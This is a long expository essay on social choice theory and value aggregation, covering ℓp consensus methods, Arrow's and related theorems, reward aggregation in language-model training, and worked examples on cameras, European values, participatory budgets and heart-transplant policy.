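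The result without charts deserves some caution because many participants probably struggled with the numbers. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of responses without charts picked it, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The choice between the two rules changed the outcome in 15% of cases in a large dataset of everyday moral dilemmas, but in only 0.7% of cases in the Moral Machine study.

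These experiments are evidence against using either end of the scale to divide benefits. They are weaker evidence about p, because participants compared how much each group gained, not how far official priorities were from people's beliefs. Someone who wants money shared evenly may still see no reason to move a city's values towards those of its most extreme resident.

### The same choice in training language models

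Developers who train a language model on feedback from several groups also have to combine the groups' views. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that training a single reward model on everyone's pooled labels to score answers already implicitly applies an aggregation rule.

An explicit alternative is the power mean. If rᵢ is the reward for group i and αᵢ its weight, the combined reward is

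( Σᵢ αᵢ rᵢᵖ )^(1/p), with p ≤ 1

With equal weights, p = 1 gives the average. *Optimal Voting* (2026), which applies the power mean to elections, identifies p = 0 with the Nash product. At p = −∞, only the lowest reward counts. Lowering p here has a similar effect to raising it in the ℓp method, because high rewards are good and large distances are bad.

*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) combines the two approaches. It gives each group a target set, which contains every combination of rewards the group would accept, for example for safety and helpfulness. The method either looks for a model that satisfies all the groups at once or minimises malfare, an aggregate of the groups' distances from their target sets. This is close to the ℓp method, but it measures distance from the edge of what a group accepts rather than from its ideal. If D would accept any safety weight from 0.3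 to 0.5, D's distance from a consensus of 0.45 is zero. Distance from a target set is therefore a more plausible measure of harm than distance from an opinion, although it requires asking people what they would accept.

The trade-off between the average and the minimum also appears in training. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) trained three small models to match the survey answers of different countries and demographic groups. Averaging the groups' rewards neglected the worst-matched group, and using only the lowest reward reduced overall performance. The paper's method gives more weight to groups that the model currently matches poorly, while still including the others. It improved the worst group's result by up to 28% over averaging, and in most configurations it performed better overall than the minimum rule. The targets were another model's predictions of each group's answers,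 so the gains depend on the accuracy of those predictions.

Training for the worst-off group works less well when developers know little about that group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF, the standard method for such training, has limitations when few of the people giving feedback belong to the minority. A consensus at p = ∞ is vulnerable for a similar reason, since it depends entirely on the most extreme figures, and each may come from a single person.

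Nobody has found a technical criterion that picks the right exponent. Wu and Bodhwani argue that in high-stakes settings an aggregation rule may need a participatory or institutional justification, and that predictive performance alone is not enough. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) suggests computing a small portfolio of policies that covers the whole range of p. For the order of values in the population-weighted European data, the portfolio would need only two entries, one with permissiveness first and one with religiosity first. People could then debate those two orders instead of p.

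## What social choice theory allows and rules out

Choosing p means starting with a method and judging how fair its results are. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow started instead with a list of properties that any method of combining rankings should have, and proved that no method has all of them when there are three or more alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that the theorem applies to orderings of any kind, including conflicting rankings of values.

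### Arrow's conditions

For a group that ranks safety, privacy and fairness, the conditions are:

- Universal domain: the method returns a result whatever rankings people submit.
- Ordering: the result is a ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone ranks safety above privacy, so does the consensus.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the consensus order of safety and privacy depends only on how each person orders those two.
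- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose preferences the consensus always follows.

With only two values, a majority vote meets all five conditions, so the theorem does not apply to the camera example or to Europe's choice between religiosity and permissiveness. It does apply to the five values in the Dutch survey. With three or more values, a majority vote fails only the ordering condition.

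Kemeny's rule always returns a ranking, and the condition it gives up is independence. Suppose seven people rank the three values, and then two of them move fairness from last place to first:

| | Rankings | Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 × safety, privacy, fairness; 3 × privacy, fairness, safety | safety, privacy, fairness |
| After | 2 × safety, privacy, fairness; 2 × fairness, safety, privacy; 3 × privacy, fairness, safety | privacy, fairness, safety |

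The same four of the seven people rank safety above privacy in both sets of rankings. But the second set contains a cycle: safety beats privacy by four to three, privacy beats fairness by five to two, and fairness beats safety by five to two. Kemeny's rule breaks this cycle by discarding the narrowest majority, which is the one for safety over privacy. Safety therefore falls from first place to last, even though nobody has changed their mind about how it compares with privacy.

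When majority preferences form a cycle, any method that returns a strict ranking has to overrule at least one majority, and the narrowest is a sensible choice. Still, a council that had published the first ranking would struggle to explain the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow regarded his conditions as value judgments and recognised that a method need not always satisfy all of them.

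A group can also avoid the theorem's conclusion if its members' rankings are similar enough. With three values, majorities cannot form a cycle if there is some value that nobody ranks last. The same holds if there is a value that nobody ranks first, or one that nobody ranks in the middle. In the second set of rankings above, each value is last for somebody. Some political theorists expect deliberation to help, because people who come to see a dispute in the same terms may order the options along a common line, which rules out cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the evidence from deliberative opinion polls as consistent with this, but says more evidence is needed.

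### Weights and comparisons between people

Value weights seem to avoid the problem. An ℓp consensus gives each value one number, so ranking the values by these numbers cannot produce a cycle. If the consensus takes the midpoint when a range of numbers fits equally well, each number depends only on people's weights on that value, and the consensus gives safety more weight than privacy whenever everyone does.

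Averaging weights works only if a unit of weight means the same thing for everyone. In the camera example, A to D put privacy ahead of safety by 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which adds up to 2.0, and E puts safety ahead by 0.8, so the mean ranks privacy first. If each unit of E's weight expressed three times as much concern as a unit of anyone else's, E's lead for safety would count as 2.4, and safety would come first. The five pairs of weights don't show whether the units are equal. Arrow thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense, so he allowed only rankings.

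Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework in 1970 to cover numbers as well. Sen's approach is to state which changes of scale would leave the information in people's numbers intact, and to require that such changes never alter the result. If each person's numbers have their own unit and their own zero, the impossibility returns. It disappears once people's scales have something in common:

| What people's scales share | Changes that must not alter the result | A rule that becomes possible |
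|---|---|---|
| Nothing | multiplying and shifting each person's numbers separately | none |
| Levels | applying the same increasing function to everyone's numbers | leximin |
| Units | multiplying everyone's numbers by the same amount, then shifting each person's separately | utilitarian sum |
| Zero | applying a different increasing function to each person's numbers, with zero fixed | counting the people below zero |

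If welfare levels are comparable between people, we can meaningfully say that one person is worse off than another, and if welfare units are comparable, that one person gains more than another loses.

Later theorems show that each kind of comparison leaves few possible rules. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved in 1977 that if only units are comparable, a rule that treats people alike and meets slightly strengthened versions of Arrow's conditions must be the utilitarian sum. For the case where only levels are comparable, they derived leximin by adding two requirements. Separability means that people who are indifferent between all the options don't affect the result, and minimal equity means that whoever is best off under every option doesn't always get their way. Kevin Roberts showed in 1980 that without these two requirements, the rule has to follow the preferences of whoever occupies one fixed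 position in the ranking from worst-off to best-off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that if both levels and units are comparable, separability and minimal equity leave only leximin and rules that match the utilitarian sum except when totals tie.

These results suggest a different way to label the exponents. Suppose the options are the values, and a person's number for each option is the weight they give it. Ranking the values by their mean weights then requires only comparable units, so p = 2 is the utilitarian rule. Ranking them by their median weights (p = 1) requires only comparable levels, and is a rule of the kind Roberts described, with the middle position determining the ranking. The midpoint at p = ∞ requires both. The usual labels instead treat every possible consensus as an option and a person's gap from it as their loss.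 Calling p = 1 utilitarian then assumes that a gap of 0.1 is equally bad for everyone.

Judgements of actions have one advantage over weights, because they have a natural zero between promoting a value and harming it. One person's +0.8 may be another's +0.3, but both mean that the action helps. A group that used only the signs could count how many members think a norm harms safety. This is crude, since a slight harm counts as much as a disaster, but averaging the scores requires the much stronger assumption that +0.8 means the same to everyone. That assumption is also the main difficulty for voting systems that ask people to grade candidates.

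### What equal totals assume

Requiring everyone's weights to sum to one sets the unit by assumption. Each person gets the same total to distribute, as if everyone cared equally about the matter as a whole. If E walks through the corridor alone every night and D is hardly ever at home, E may care more than D, but their weights cannot show the difference.

Majority voting rests on a similar assumption, since it maximises total utility if everyone has the same amount at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when stakes differ, the total is highest if each person's vote counts in proportion to their stake. The social influence weights in the ℓp formula can make the same correction. If E has three times as much at stake as each of the others, the mean weight on safety rises from 0.38 to 0.53, and safety ranks first. Someone would have to judge what each resident has at stake, because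 the weights themselves don't measure this.

Giving everyone the same total weight also favours people with a single concern. Someone who cares about only one value gives it a weight of 1, while someone who cares just as strongly about each of five values can give each only 0.2, and so has much less influence on the consensus about any one of them. Setting each person's highest weight to 1 instead would give the second person five times the total weight of the first.

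The best defence of equal totals is that they are a rule of political equality, not a measurement of how much people care. One person, one vote doesn't imply that all voters feel equally strongly. A city can likewise give every resident's concerns the same total weight without assuming that all residents care equally.

### Why only the mean sums to one

The requirement that weights sum to one also restricts the choice of exponent. Here are three people with mirror-image priorities, and the consensus when each value is computed separately:

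| | Safety | Privacy | Fairness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Person 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Median (p = 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Mean (p = 2) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Midpoint (p = ∞) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

A theorem by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner explains why only the mean works. It has four conditions:

- There are at least three values.
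- The method accepts any non-negative weights that sum to one, and returns weights of the same kind.
- The consensus weight on a value depends only on people's weights on that value.
- If everyone gives a value zero weight, so does the consensus.

The method must then be a weighted arithmetic mean, with the same influence weights for every value.

The proof is short. Let x be the list of everyone's weights on safety and y the list of their weights on privacy. Their weights on fairness are then 1 − x − y, where 1 stands for a list of ones. If f, g and h are the functions that produce the three consensus weights, then

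f(x) + g(y) + h(1 − x − y) = 1

Suppose nobody cares about privacy, so that y is zero and g(y) is too. This gives f(x) + h(1 − x) = 1. Setting x to zero instead gives g(y) + h(1 − y) = 1, so f and g are the same function. Since f(x) + h(1 − x) = 1 holds for every possible list, it also holds for x + y, which gives f(x + y) + h(1 − x − y) = 1. Comparing this with the first equation shows that

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)

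Any nonnegative function with this property must be a weighted sum, Σ wᵢxᵢ. If everyone puts all their weight on safety, the consensus must do the same, so the influence weights wᵢ add up to one.

With two values, the only requirement is f(x) + g(1 − x) = 1, which medians and midpoints also satisfy, so every exponent gave valid weights in the camera example. With three or more values and three or more people, p = 2 is the only exponent that gives valid weights while treating each value separately.

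In the same year, 1981, Kevin McConway published a parallel theorem for combining probabilities. For values, its main condition is that merging two values before the calculation gives the same result as merging them afterwards. The median fails this condition. If privacy and fairness become one value, the three people give it 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, so its median is 0.8, but the separate medians add up to 0.4. The mean is 0.67 either way, which is an advantage when analysts decide how finely to divide the values.

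The theorem allows one person to have all the influence, so a plain average requires the further assumption that people are treated alike. The theorem doesn't cover judgements of actions, so Hylland and Zeckhauser's impossibility result still applies to averaging weights and judgements separately.

### Repairing the other exponents

People who prefer another exponent can divide the consensus weights by their sum, which in the three-person example turns the medians of 0.2 into 0.33 each. Or they can instead minimize the distance among weights that sum to one, as Abia Alonso does in his thesis. He introduces the solutions at p = 1, 2 and ∞ as the median, mean and midpoint of each entry separately. When there are three or more values and the weights must sum to one, this holds only for the mean at p = 2.

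At p = 1, the constraint can also create ties. In the three-person example, any weights of at least 0.2 that sum to one have the same total distance of 1.6, so each person's own weights are optimal and any of the three values can come first.

Rescaling and constrained minimisation can even put different values first. Suppose two people weight safety, privacy and fairness at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, two weight them at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and one weights them at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

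| | Safety | Privacy | Fairness | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medians | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| Rescaled medians | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 2.80 |
| Constrained minimum (one of many) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 2.40 |
| Means | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 2.56 |

The median weights sum to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 to distribute. Four of the five people agree on a weight of 0.3 for safety, so raising it adds more distance than raising the weights for privacy or fairness, on which opinions are divided. Every constrained minimum therefore leaves safety at 0.3 and divides the other 0.7 between privacy and fairness. At least one of them then ranks above safety, which loses first place because most people agree on its weight.

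Rescaling is the safer repair. It preserves the order of the medians, so the order of two values still depends only on people's weights on those two. However, the size of a rescaled median also depends on people's weights on the other values. If Person 3 in the earlier example adopts Person 2's weights, nobody's weight on safety changes, but safety's rescaled median drops from 0.33 to 0.20. A drop of that size could change whether a norm is acceptable.

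### Ratios and the geometric mean

Some surveys ask people how many times as important one value is as another. Suppose one person says safety is four times as important as privacy, and another says it is a quarter as important. The arithmetic mean makes safety 2.125 times as important as privacy. But if the survey instead asks how many times as important privacy is as safety, the same two people answer a quarter and four, and the mean makes privacy 2.125 times as important as safety. The geometric mean, which multiplies n answers and takes the n-th root, gives 1 in both cases.

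János Aczél and Thomas Saaty proved in 1983 that the geometric mean is the only rule with four properties:

- Each person's answer contributes separately and in the same way.
- If everyone gives the same ratio, the group adopts it.
- If everyone's ratio doubles, so does the group's.
- If everyone reverses the comparison, the group's ratio becomes its reciprocal.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about the arithmetic mean, because the arithmetic mean keeps shares consistent, such as those people give when they divide 100 points among several values, while the geometric mean keeps ratios consistent.

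A group can also take geometric means of weights and rescale them to sum to one. For the camera example, this gives safety a weight of 0.37, close to the arithmetic mean of 0.38. It also solves the problem with E's scale, because tripling both of E's figures raises both geometric means by the same factor. However, anyone who gives a value zero weight removes it from the consensus. In the earlier example of commuting by car, each of the three people cared about only one value, so all three geometric means are zero and can't be rescaled to sum to one.

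### Are the ℓp method's properties known?

Researchers disagree about how well the formal properties of the ℓp method have been established. Lera-Leri and colleagues say they chose their distance partly because earlier studies had examined its neutrality, monotonicity and anonymity. Abia and colleagues object that Lera-Leri and colleagues did not themselves study the method's formal properties, and that the earlier studies support some classic properties only "in very special cases".

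Both sides cite González-Pachón and Romero's *Properties underlying a preference aggregator based on satisficing logic* (2015). It examines five properties of a general family of consensus methods and proposes that if a method lacks one of them, the user can impose it as a strict or flexible constraint. This is more cautious than claiming that the methods have all five properties.

The formula itself settles much of the dispute. If everyone has equal influence, a consensus computed entry by entry behaves as follows:

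| Property | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| Anonymity: exchanging two people changes nothing | yes |
| Neutrality: renaming the values only renames the result | yes |
| Unanimity: if all tables are identical, the consensus is the same table | yes |
| Monotonicity: raising one person's figure never lowers the consensus figure | yes, if ties go to the middle of the tied range |
| Decisiveness: there is only one best answer | guaranteed only for p strictly between 1 and ∞ |
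| Preferences never form a cycle | no |
| Weights on three or more values sum to one | guaranteed only at p = 2 |
| A norm that everyone favours gets a positive score | no |

Abia and colleagues are too harsh about the first four properties, which hold at every exponent. But these properties describe a single table of numbers, and a value system combines two. The last row shows that even if each table behaves well, the decisions they produce together may not.

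Users cannot always add a missing property without losing another. Ruling out cycles at p = 1 turns the method into Kemeny's rule, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Requiring medians to sum to one can change which value ranks first.

Abia Alonso and colleagues make the complaint about ethical properties, which they say matter more for value systems than classic axioms such as monotonicity. Their complaint is fair for exponents p between 1 and ∞. Lera-Leri and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier ethical interpretations covered only p = 1 and p = ∞. According to Salas-Molina and colleagues, González-Pachón and Romero's 2016 technique could also handle only these two exponents.

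The contrast between ethical properties and classic axioms is exaggerated, though, since anonymity and non-dictatorship are ethical demands. In his thesis, Abia Alonso criticises the ℓp method for lacking a guiding principle and proposes the main alternative, an action-oriented method. But the principle he offers only restates what that method minimises, so the method satisfies it automatically. A more informative property would be one that a method could fail, such as never rejecting a norm that everyone favours.

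### From elections to AI systems

Developers of AI systems face the same choice of axioms when they train models on feedback from people who disagree. In 2024, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that social choice theory should guide decisions about whose feedback to collect, what form it should take and how to combine it. They consider independence of clones a relevant axiom. It requires that adding near-copies of an option not change the outcome, which matters here because a language model can easily produce ten versions of one answer. Action-oriented aggregation violates the same principle when the list of actions contains near-copies of a proposal.

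Abia and colleagues also think social choice is a good starting point, but they expect most of its axioms to need generalising, because values, unlike election candidates, come with judgements of actions. *Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria* (2025) moves towards this by studying a setting where people have preferences over criteria, each option either meets a criterion or doesn't, and a method uses this information to select or rank the options. The paper identifies the axioms that single out one such method, the intersection initial segment rule. If the criteria are values and the options are norms, this is close to choosing norms when people share yes-or-no judgements of which norms meet which values. It doesn't cover disagreement about what a value requires.

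The paper was prompted by the political scientist Hannu Nurmi, who asked how a group should choose a voting rule when its members disagree about which properties a rule should have. Residents who cannot agree on an exponent could say how much they care about independence, protection for outliers or a unique answer, then use a method that combines those opinions to choose one. They would need to agree on that method.

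## How the consensus changes which norms count as aligned

The choice of aggregation method matters to people who have to live under a group's norms only if it changes which norms the group adopts. It does in the shared building, where the consensus weights give the corridor cameras a negative score at p = 1 and p = 2 but a positive score at p = ∞.

### How a value system scores a norm

A norm's score is usually the weighted sum of its judgements under each value. The main alternative requires only a ranking of the values and gives priority to norms that serve the higher-ranked ones.

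*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) defines a norm's alignment with a single value by the norm's consequences. For each value, a person prefers one state of the world to another to a degree between −1 and +1. The alignment is the person's average preference for each new state over the previous one, taken across all the steps in every sequence of events that could unfold under the norm. Suppose the cameras could lead to two sequences. In the first, a burglar stays away, which improves safety by 0.6, and the next step changes nothing. In the second, which has only one step, someone hacks the cameras and safety falls by 0.3. The alignment with safety is (0.6 + 0 − 0.3)/3 = 0.10. Unlikely sequences count as much as likely ones in this average, though Sierra and colleagues suggest using probabilities where they are known.

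Their definition already covers groups, because it lets the user combine preferences over people, over values, or over both. If both steps use averages, their order makes no difference. With other functions it can. Suppose three people judge a norm by two values:

| | First value | Second value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Person 2 | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Person 3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

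Averaging each person's judgements and then taking the median of those averages gives +0.2, but taking the median for each value first and then averaging the medians gives −0.4.

*Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) also uses plain averages over people and values. But a plain average over values treats them all as equally important, so the cameras would score (0.6 − 0.4)/2 = +0.10 for all five stakeholders, even A, who gives privacy a weight of 0.9.

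Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, give more important values more influence over which norms are chosen. For each value, the method uses a judgement of doing an action, g⁺, and a judgement of not doing it, g⁻. A norm that obliges people to do the action promotes the value by (g⁺ − g⁻)/2, and a norm that prohibits it promotes the value by the opposite amount. Permission gets a fraction of the figure for obligation, and the decision-maker chooses the fraction. A norm's score is the sum of its figures across all the values, each multiplied by the value's importance. A program looks for the set of compatible norms with the highest total score. Serramia and colleagues assume that the society's value system is already available, so whoever computes the consensus influences which norms the program selects.

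### The cameras at each exponent

With judgements of +0.6 for safety and −0.4 for privacy, the norm's score is the weight on safety minus 0.4.

| Exponent p | Consensus weight on safety | Score of the camera norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.447 | +0.05 |
| ∞ | 0.50 | +0.10 |

The sign changes near p = 2.2. The stakeholders' own scores are −0.3 for A, −0.2 for B, −0.1 for C, 0 for D and +0.5 for E, so three oppose the cameras, one is indifferent and one is in favour.

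The exponent p matters here because the norm needs a safety weight of 0.4 to count as aligned, and the consensus safety weight ranges from 0.30 to 0.50 as p rises. If the cameras did less harm to privacy, the norm would need a lower safety weight. The next table keeps the safety judgement at +0.6 and varies the privacy judgement.

| Judgement by privacy | For / against | Score at p = 1 | Score at p = 2 | Score at p = ∞ | Lowest individual score |
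|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3 / 2 | +0.04 | +0.10 | +0.20 | −0.12 |
| −0.3 | 2 / 3 | −0.03 | +0.04 | +0.15 | −0.21 |
| −0.4 | 1 / 3 | −0.10 | −0.02 | +0.10 | −0.30 |
| −0.7 | 1 / 4 | −0.31 | −0.21 | −0.05 | −0.57 |

Every exponent p gives the same verdict in the first and last rows. The group needs to argue about p only if the judgement by privacy is between about −0.26 and −0.6.

Adding a better proposal can also settle the matter. Suppose a single camera at the entrance scores +0.3 on safety and −0.1 on privacy. Its consensus score is +0.02 at p = 1, +0.05 at p = 2 and +0.10 at p = ∞. It beats the corridor cameras and no camera at every finite exponent, and ties with the corridor cameras at p = ∞. A and B would still rather have no camera, but only slightly, at −0.06 and −0.02.

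### The median and the majority

At p = 1, the consensus matches the majority's verdict in every row of the table. This always happens when there are two values, everyone shares the same judgements and has equal influence, and more than half of the group is on one side. A norm's score then rises or falls steadily with the weight on safety, so it changes sign at most once. People whose weights are below that point disagree with those above it, and the median person is on the side with more people. The same reasoning applies to the difference between two norms' scores, so the norm that most people prefer also scores higher under the median weights.

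Both conditions matter. If C and D judge the cameras at −0.2 for privacy instead of −0.4, their scores rise to +0.04 and +0.12, and three of the five stakeholders are in favour. But the consensus score stays at −0.10, because the median judgement for privacy is still −0.4 and the median weight on safety is still 0.30.

With three values, the median can support a norm that most people oppose, even if everyone makes the same judgements. In the earlier example with safety, privacy and fairness, four people gave safety a weight of 0.3 and one gave it 0.7, but the rescaled median for safety was 0.50. Suppose a norm scores +0.6 on safety and −0.5 on both privacy and fairness. The first four people oppose the norm, scoring it at −0.17, and the last supports it at +0.27. The rescaled medians give it +0.05, so the consensus supports it.

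### The mean and total welfare

The mean is more dependable because, as long as people make the same judgements, mean weights give every norm the average of people's own scores, however many values there are. In the three-value example, that average is −0.08.

If the scores measure gains and losses on a common scale, a utilitarian choosing norms should therefore use p = 2 rather than p = 1. The two consensus scores have opposite signs when the judgement by privacy is −0.3. The individual scores are then −0.21, −0.12, −0.03, +0.06 and +0.51, which add up to +0.21, so the cameras increase total welfare. The p = 1 consensus gives the cameras a negative score because three of the five people are against them and the median does not depend on how much E gains.

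The result fails if a weighted sum cannot represent someone's priorities, for example if A would not give up any privacy, however large the gain in safety. It also fails when judgements differ, as in the case where averaging led to the rejection of a norm that everyone favoured.

### The midpoint and the worst-off person

Maximin, the rule of making the worst-off person as well off as possible, gives a different result for the cameras than the p = ∞ consensus does, although the literature associates the two. The consensus gives the cameras +0.10. With the cameras, the worst-off person is A, at −0.3, so maximin rules them out if everyone scores 0 without them.

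This is because p = ∞ limits how far anyone is from the official weights, not how much anyone would lose under a norm. Under these assumptions, p = ∞ never rules out a norm that passes the maximin test, because a norm that leaves nobody below zero also scores at least zero at the midpoint.

The result depends heavily on how the stakeholders score the absence of the norm. In an example about European countries, Serramia and colleagues (2023) assume that not doing something demotes a value exactly as much as doing it promotes the value. If so, each stakeholder's score without the cameras is the negative of their score with them, so A gets +0.3 without the cameras and E gets −0.5. Since −0.5 is worse than A's −0.3 with the cameras, maximin favours installing them, and the two methods agree.

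They agree for every norm of this kind. With two values and shared judgements, the midpoint weights give a norm the average of the highest and lowest individual scores. That average is positive exactly when the lowest score with the norm is higher than the lowest score without it. Anyone who defends p = ∞ as a way to protect the worst-off therefore has to argue that E suffers from the lack of cameras, rather than merely misses out on a benefit. That may be true of a resident who is afraid to walk through the corridor at night, but is much less plausible for someone who just likes gadgets.

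### Adoption and divorce in Europe

Serramia and colleagues illustrate their method with norms that permit or prohibit divorce and adoption by homosexual couples. They take each country's weights on religiosity and permissiveness from the European Values Study, as Lera-Leri and colleagues do. Permitting adoption scores +0.56 in Sweden, +0.07 in the Czech Republic and −0.62 in Albania. Permitting divorce scores +0.70, +0.25 and −0.29 in the same three countries, in that order. The method therefore recommends permitting both in Sweden and the Czech Republic, and prohibiting both in Albania.

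Applying the same weighted sum to the population-weighted consensus of Lera-Leri and colleagues shows what the exponent does to such a norm:

| Exponent p | Weight on religiosity | Adoption by religiosity | Adoption by permissiveness | Score for permitting adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.007 | 0.187 | +0.11 |
| 2 | 0.495 | −0.128 | 0.059 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0.521 | −0.154 | 0.015 | −0.07 |
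| ∞ | 0.580 | −0.148 | −0.077 | −0.12 |

Permitting adoption is aligned with Europe's values at p = 1 and misaligned at every other exponent in the table. This change can't be detected from the order of the two values alone, because religiosity overtakes permissiveness only later, between p = 2 and p = 3. Permitting divorce is aligned at every exponent because the judgements of divorce remain positive.

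The small negative score at p = 2 deserves little confidence. It comes from averaging weights and judgements separately, which alone can change the sign. When Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic have equal influence, their scores for permitting adoption average +0.003, but the score calculated from their averaged weights and judgements is −0.011. Also, the survey asked whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, which is a slightly different question from whether they should be able to adopt.

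### Ties and small changes in a ranking

If the consensus is only a ranking, it has to be converted into numbers before computing a weighted sum. Serramia and colleagues give the lowest-ranked values a relevance of 1, and values at each higher level a relevance of 1 plus the sum of the relevances below them. With strict rankings this produces 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In their running example, people walking through a town come across litter, and the relevant values are civility and timeliness. The three candidate norms are incompatible or redundant with one another, so the town can adopt only one.

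| Norm | By civility | By timeliness | Score, civility first | Score, tie | Score, timeliness first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must clear litter in one's way | +0.4 | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Must clear all litter one sees | +0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| May kick litter aside | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

The method selects the duty to clear litter in one's way when civility ranks first, and permission to kick the litter aside when timeliness does. If the two values tie, none of the norms is better than having no norm.

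The conversion into numbers can matter as much as the order of the values. A relevance of 2 against 1 gives weights of 0.67 and 0.33. With civility still ranked first, the duty to clear all litter would win if civility's weight were above 0.83, and all three norms would score below zero if it were between 0.50 and 0.56.

An ℓp consensus makes such ties common. In the Dutch energy data, cost-effectiveness ties with nature and landscape at p = 1, ranks above it at p = 2, and ties with all the other values at p = ∞. Suppose an energy policy scores +0.5 on nature and landscape, −0.4 on cost-effectiveness and zero on the other values. At p = 1, both values have a relevance of 2, so the policy's overall score is +0.2. At p = 2, the relevance of cost-effectiveness is 4 while that of nature and landscape is still 2, and the score falls to −0.6. At p = ∞, both have a relevance of 1 and the score is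 +0.1, so the policy counts as aligned at p = 1 and p = ∞ but not at p = 2.

Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, use no relevance numbers. The decision-maker states only which values each norm promotes. The method ranks the norms by the values they promote, and then ranks sets of norms, preferring sets with the best norms and, among equals, larger sets. In their example of an airport border, one norm lets everybody cross freely and promotes free movement. Six others require identity documents, a security check or customs forms, and promote safety. The free-crossing norm is incompatible with all six.

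If free movement ranks first, the method selects free crossing alone. If safety ranks first, it selects three checks: a document, a security check and a customs form. If the two values tie, all seven norms rank equally and the method selects the larger set, so travellers face the checks only because someone thought of more norms for safety than for free movement.

Serramia and his co-authors prefer the ranking approach to weighted sums because weighted sums can favor what they call mediocre norms. *Value-aligned AI*, by Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, describes these as norms that do nothing for the most important values but have small positive scores from lesser ones. For example, if the top value has a relevance of 2 and the next a relevance of 1, a norm that promotes the top value by 0.8 scores 1.6. Four norms that each promote the lower value by 0.5 score 2.0 together and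 displace it. This is a fault if the group wants the top value to take priority over everything below it. If the group means only that the top value matters twice as much as the next, the four norms are the right choice, and a strict ranking would be wrong because it lets a trivial gain on the top value outweigh large losses on the others.

### Participatory budgets

Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment in Participatory Budgeting*, score spending proposals the same way as norms. They cite United Nations figures showing that participatory budgets normally attract 1% to 15% of voters and cover 1% to 10% of public spending. The method scores every affordable package of compatible proposals by its total votes and by its alignment with a value system. It discards a package if another scores at least as high on both measures and higher on at least one. To choose among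 the rest, it treats the voters and the value system as two sides in a negotiation. One of its two rules picks the package with the highest product of votes and alignment. Suppose three packages have 900 votes and an alignment of 2, 700 votes and 6, and 400 votes and 8. The products are 1,800, 4,200 and 3,200, so the second package wins.

Abia and colleagues cite the method of combining votes with a value system in favour of a society-wide value system. In two real budgeting processes, Serramia and colleagues found that this method need not compromise the will of the voters. But these tests used the government's value system, which Serramia and colleagues derived by taking values from the chapters of government action plans and ranking them by planned expenditure. They argue that an elected government can represent residents who didn't take part in the budget vote. The tests therefore support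 combining votes with a value system, but they don't show how well an aggregate of residents' own value systems would represent those who didn't take part. The case for using the government's values is weaker where few people vote in general elections, and Abia and colleagues note that turnout has declined worldwide since the 1980s.

*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a process in which a committee set the weights for eight jointly defined areas of impact. Each participant read 30 randomly chosen proposals and marked which areas each one served, which gave every project a value profile. The final budget combined individual votes with group deliberation. Its total value score was 86.0, compared with 71.0 and 68.5 for hypothetical budgets based on only one of the two, and its distribution across the areas stayed close to the committee's weights.

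Because these totals are sums over projects, splitting a cycle path into two proposals that each keep the full score doubles its contribution. Serramia and colleagues assume that organisers have already merged any proposals that belong together.

### Heart transplants

The heart-transplant study uses averaged weights to design a whole policy. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, 26 people from academic communities compared pairs of possible results for the American allocation system, answering about 40 questions each. Another 22 people started and gave up. A program worked out each person's weights on six outcomes and took the mean:

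| Outcome | Mean weight | Current policy | Optimised policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within one year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 59.5% |
| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 | 58.8% | 66.2% |
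| Miles travelled per donor heart | 0.04 | 610 | 731 |

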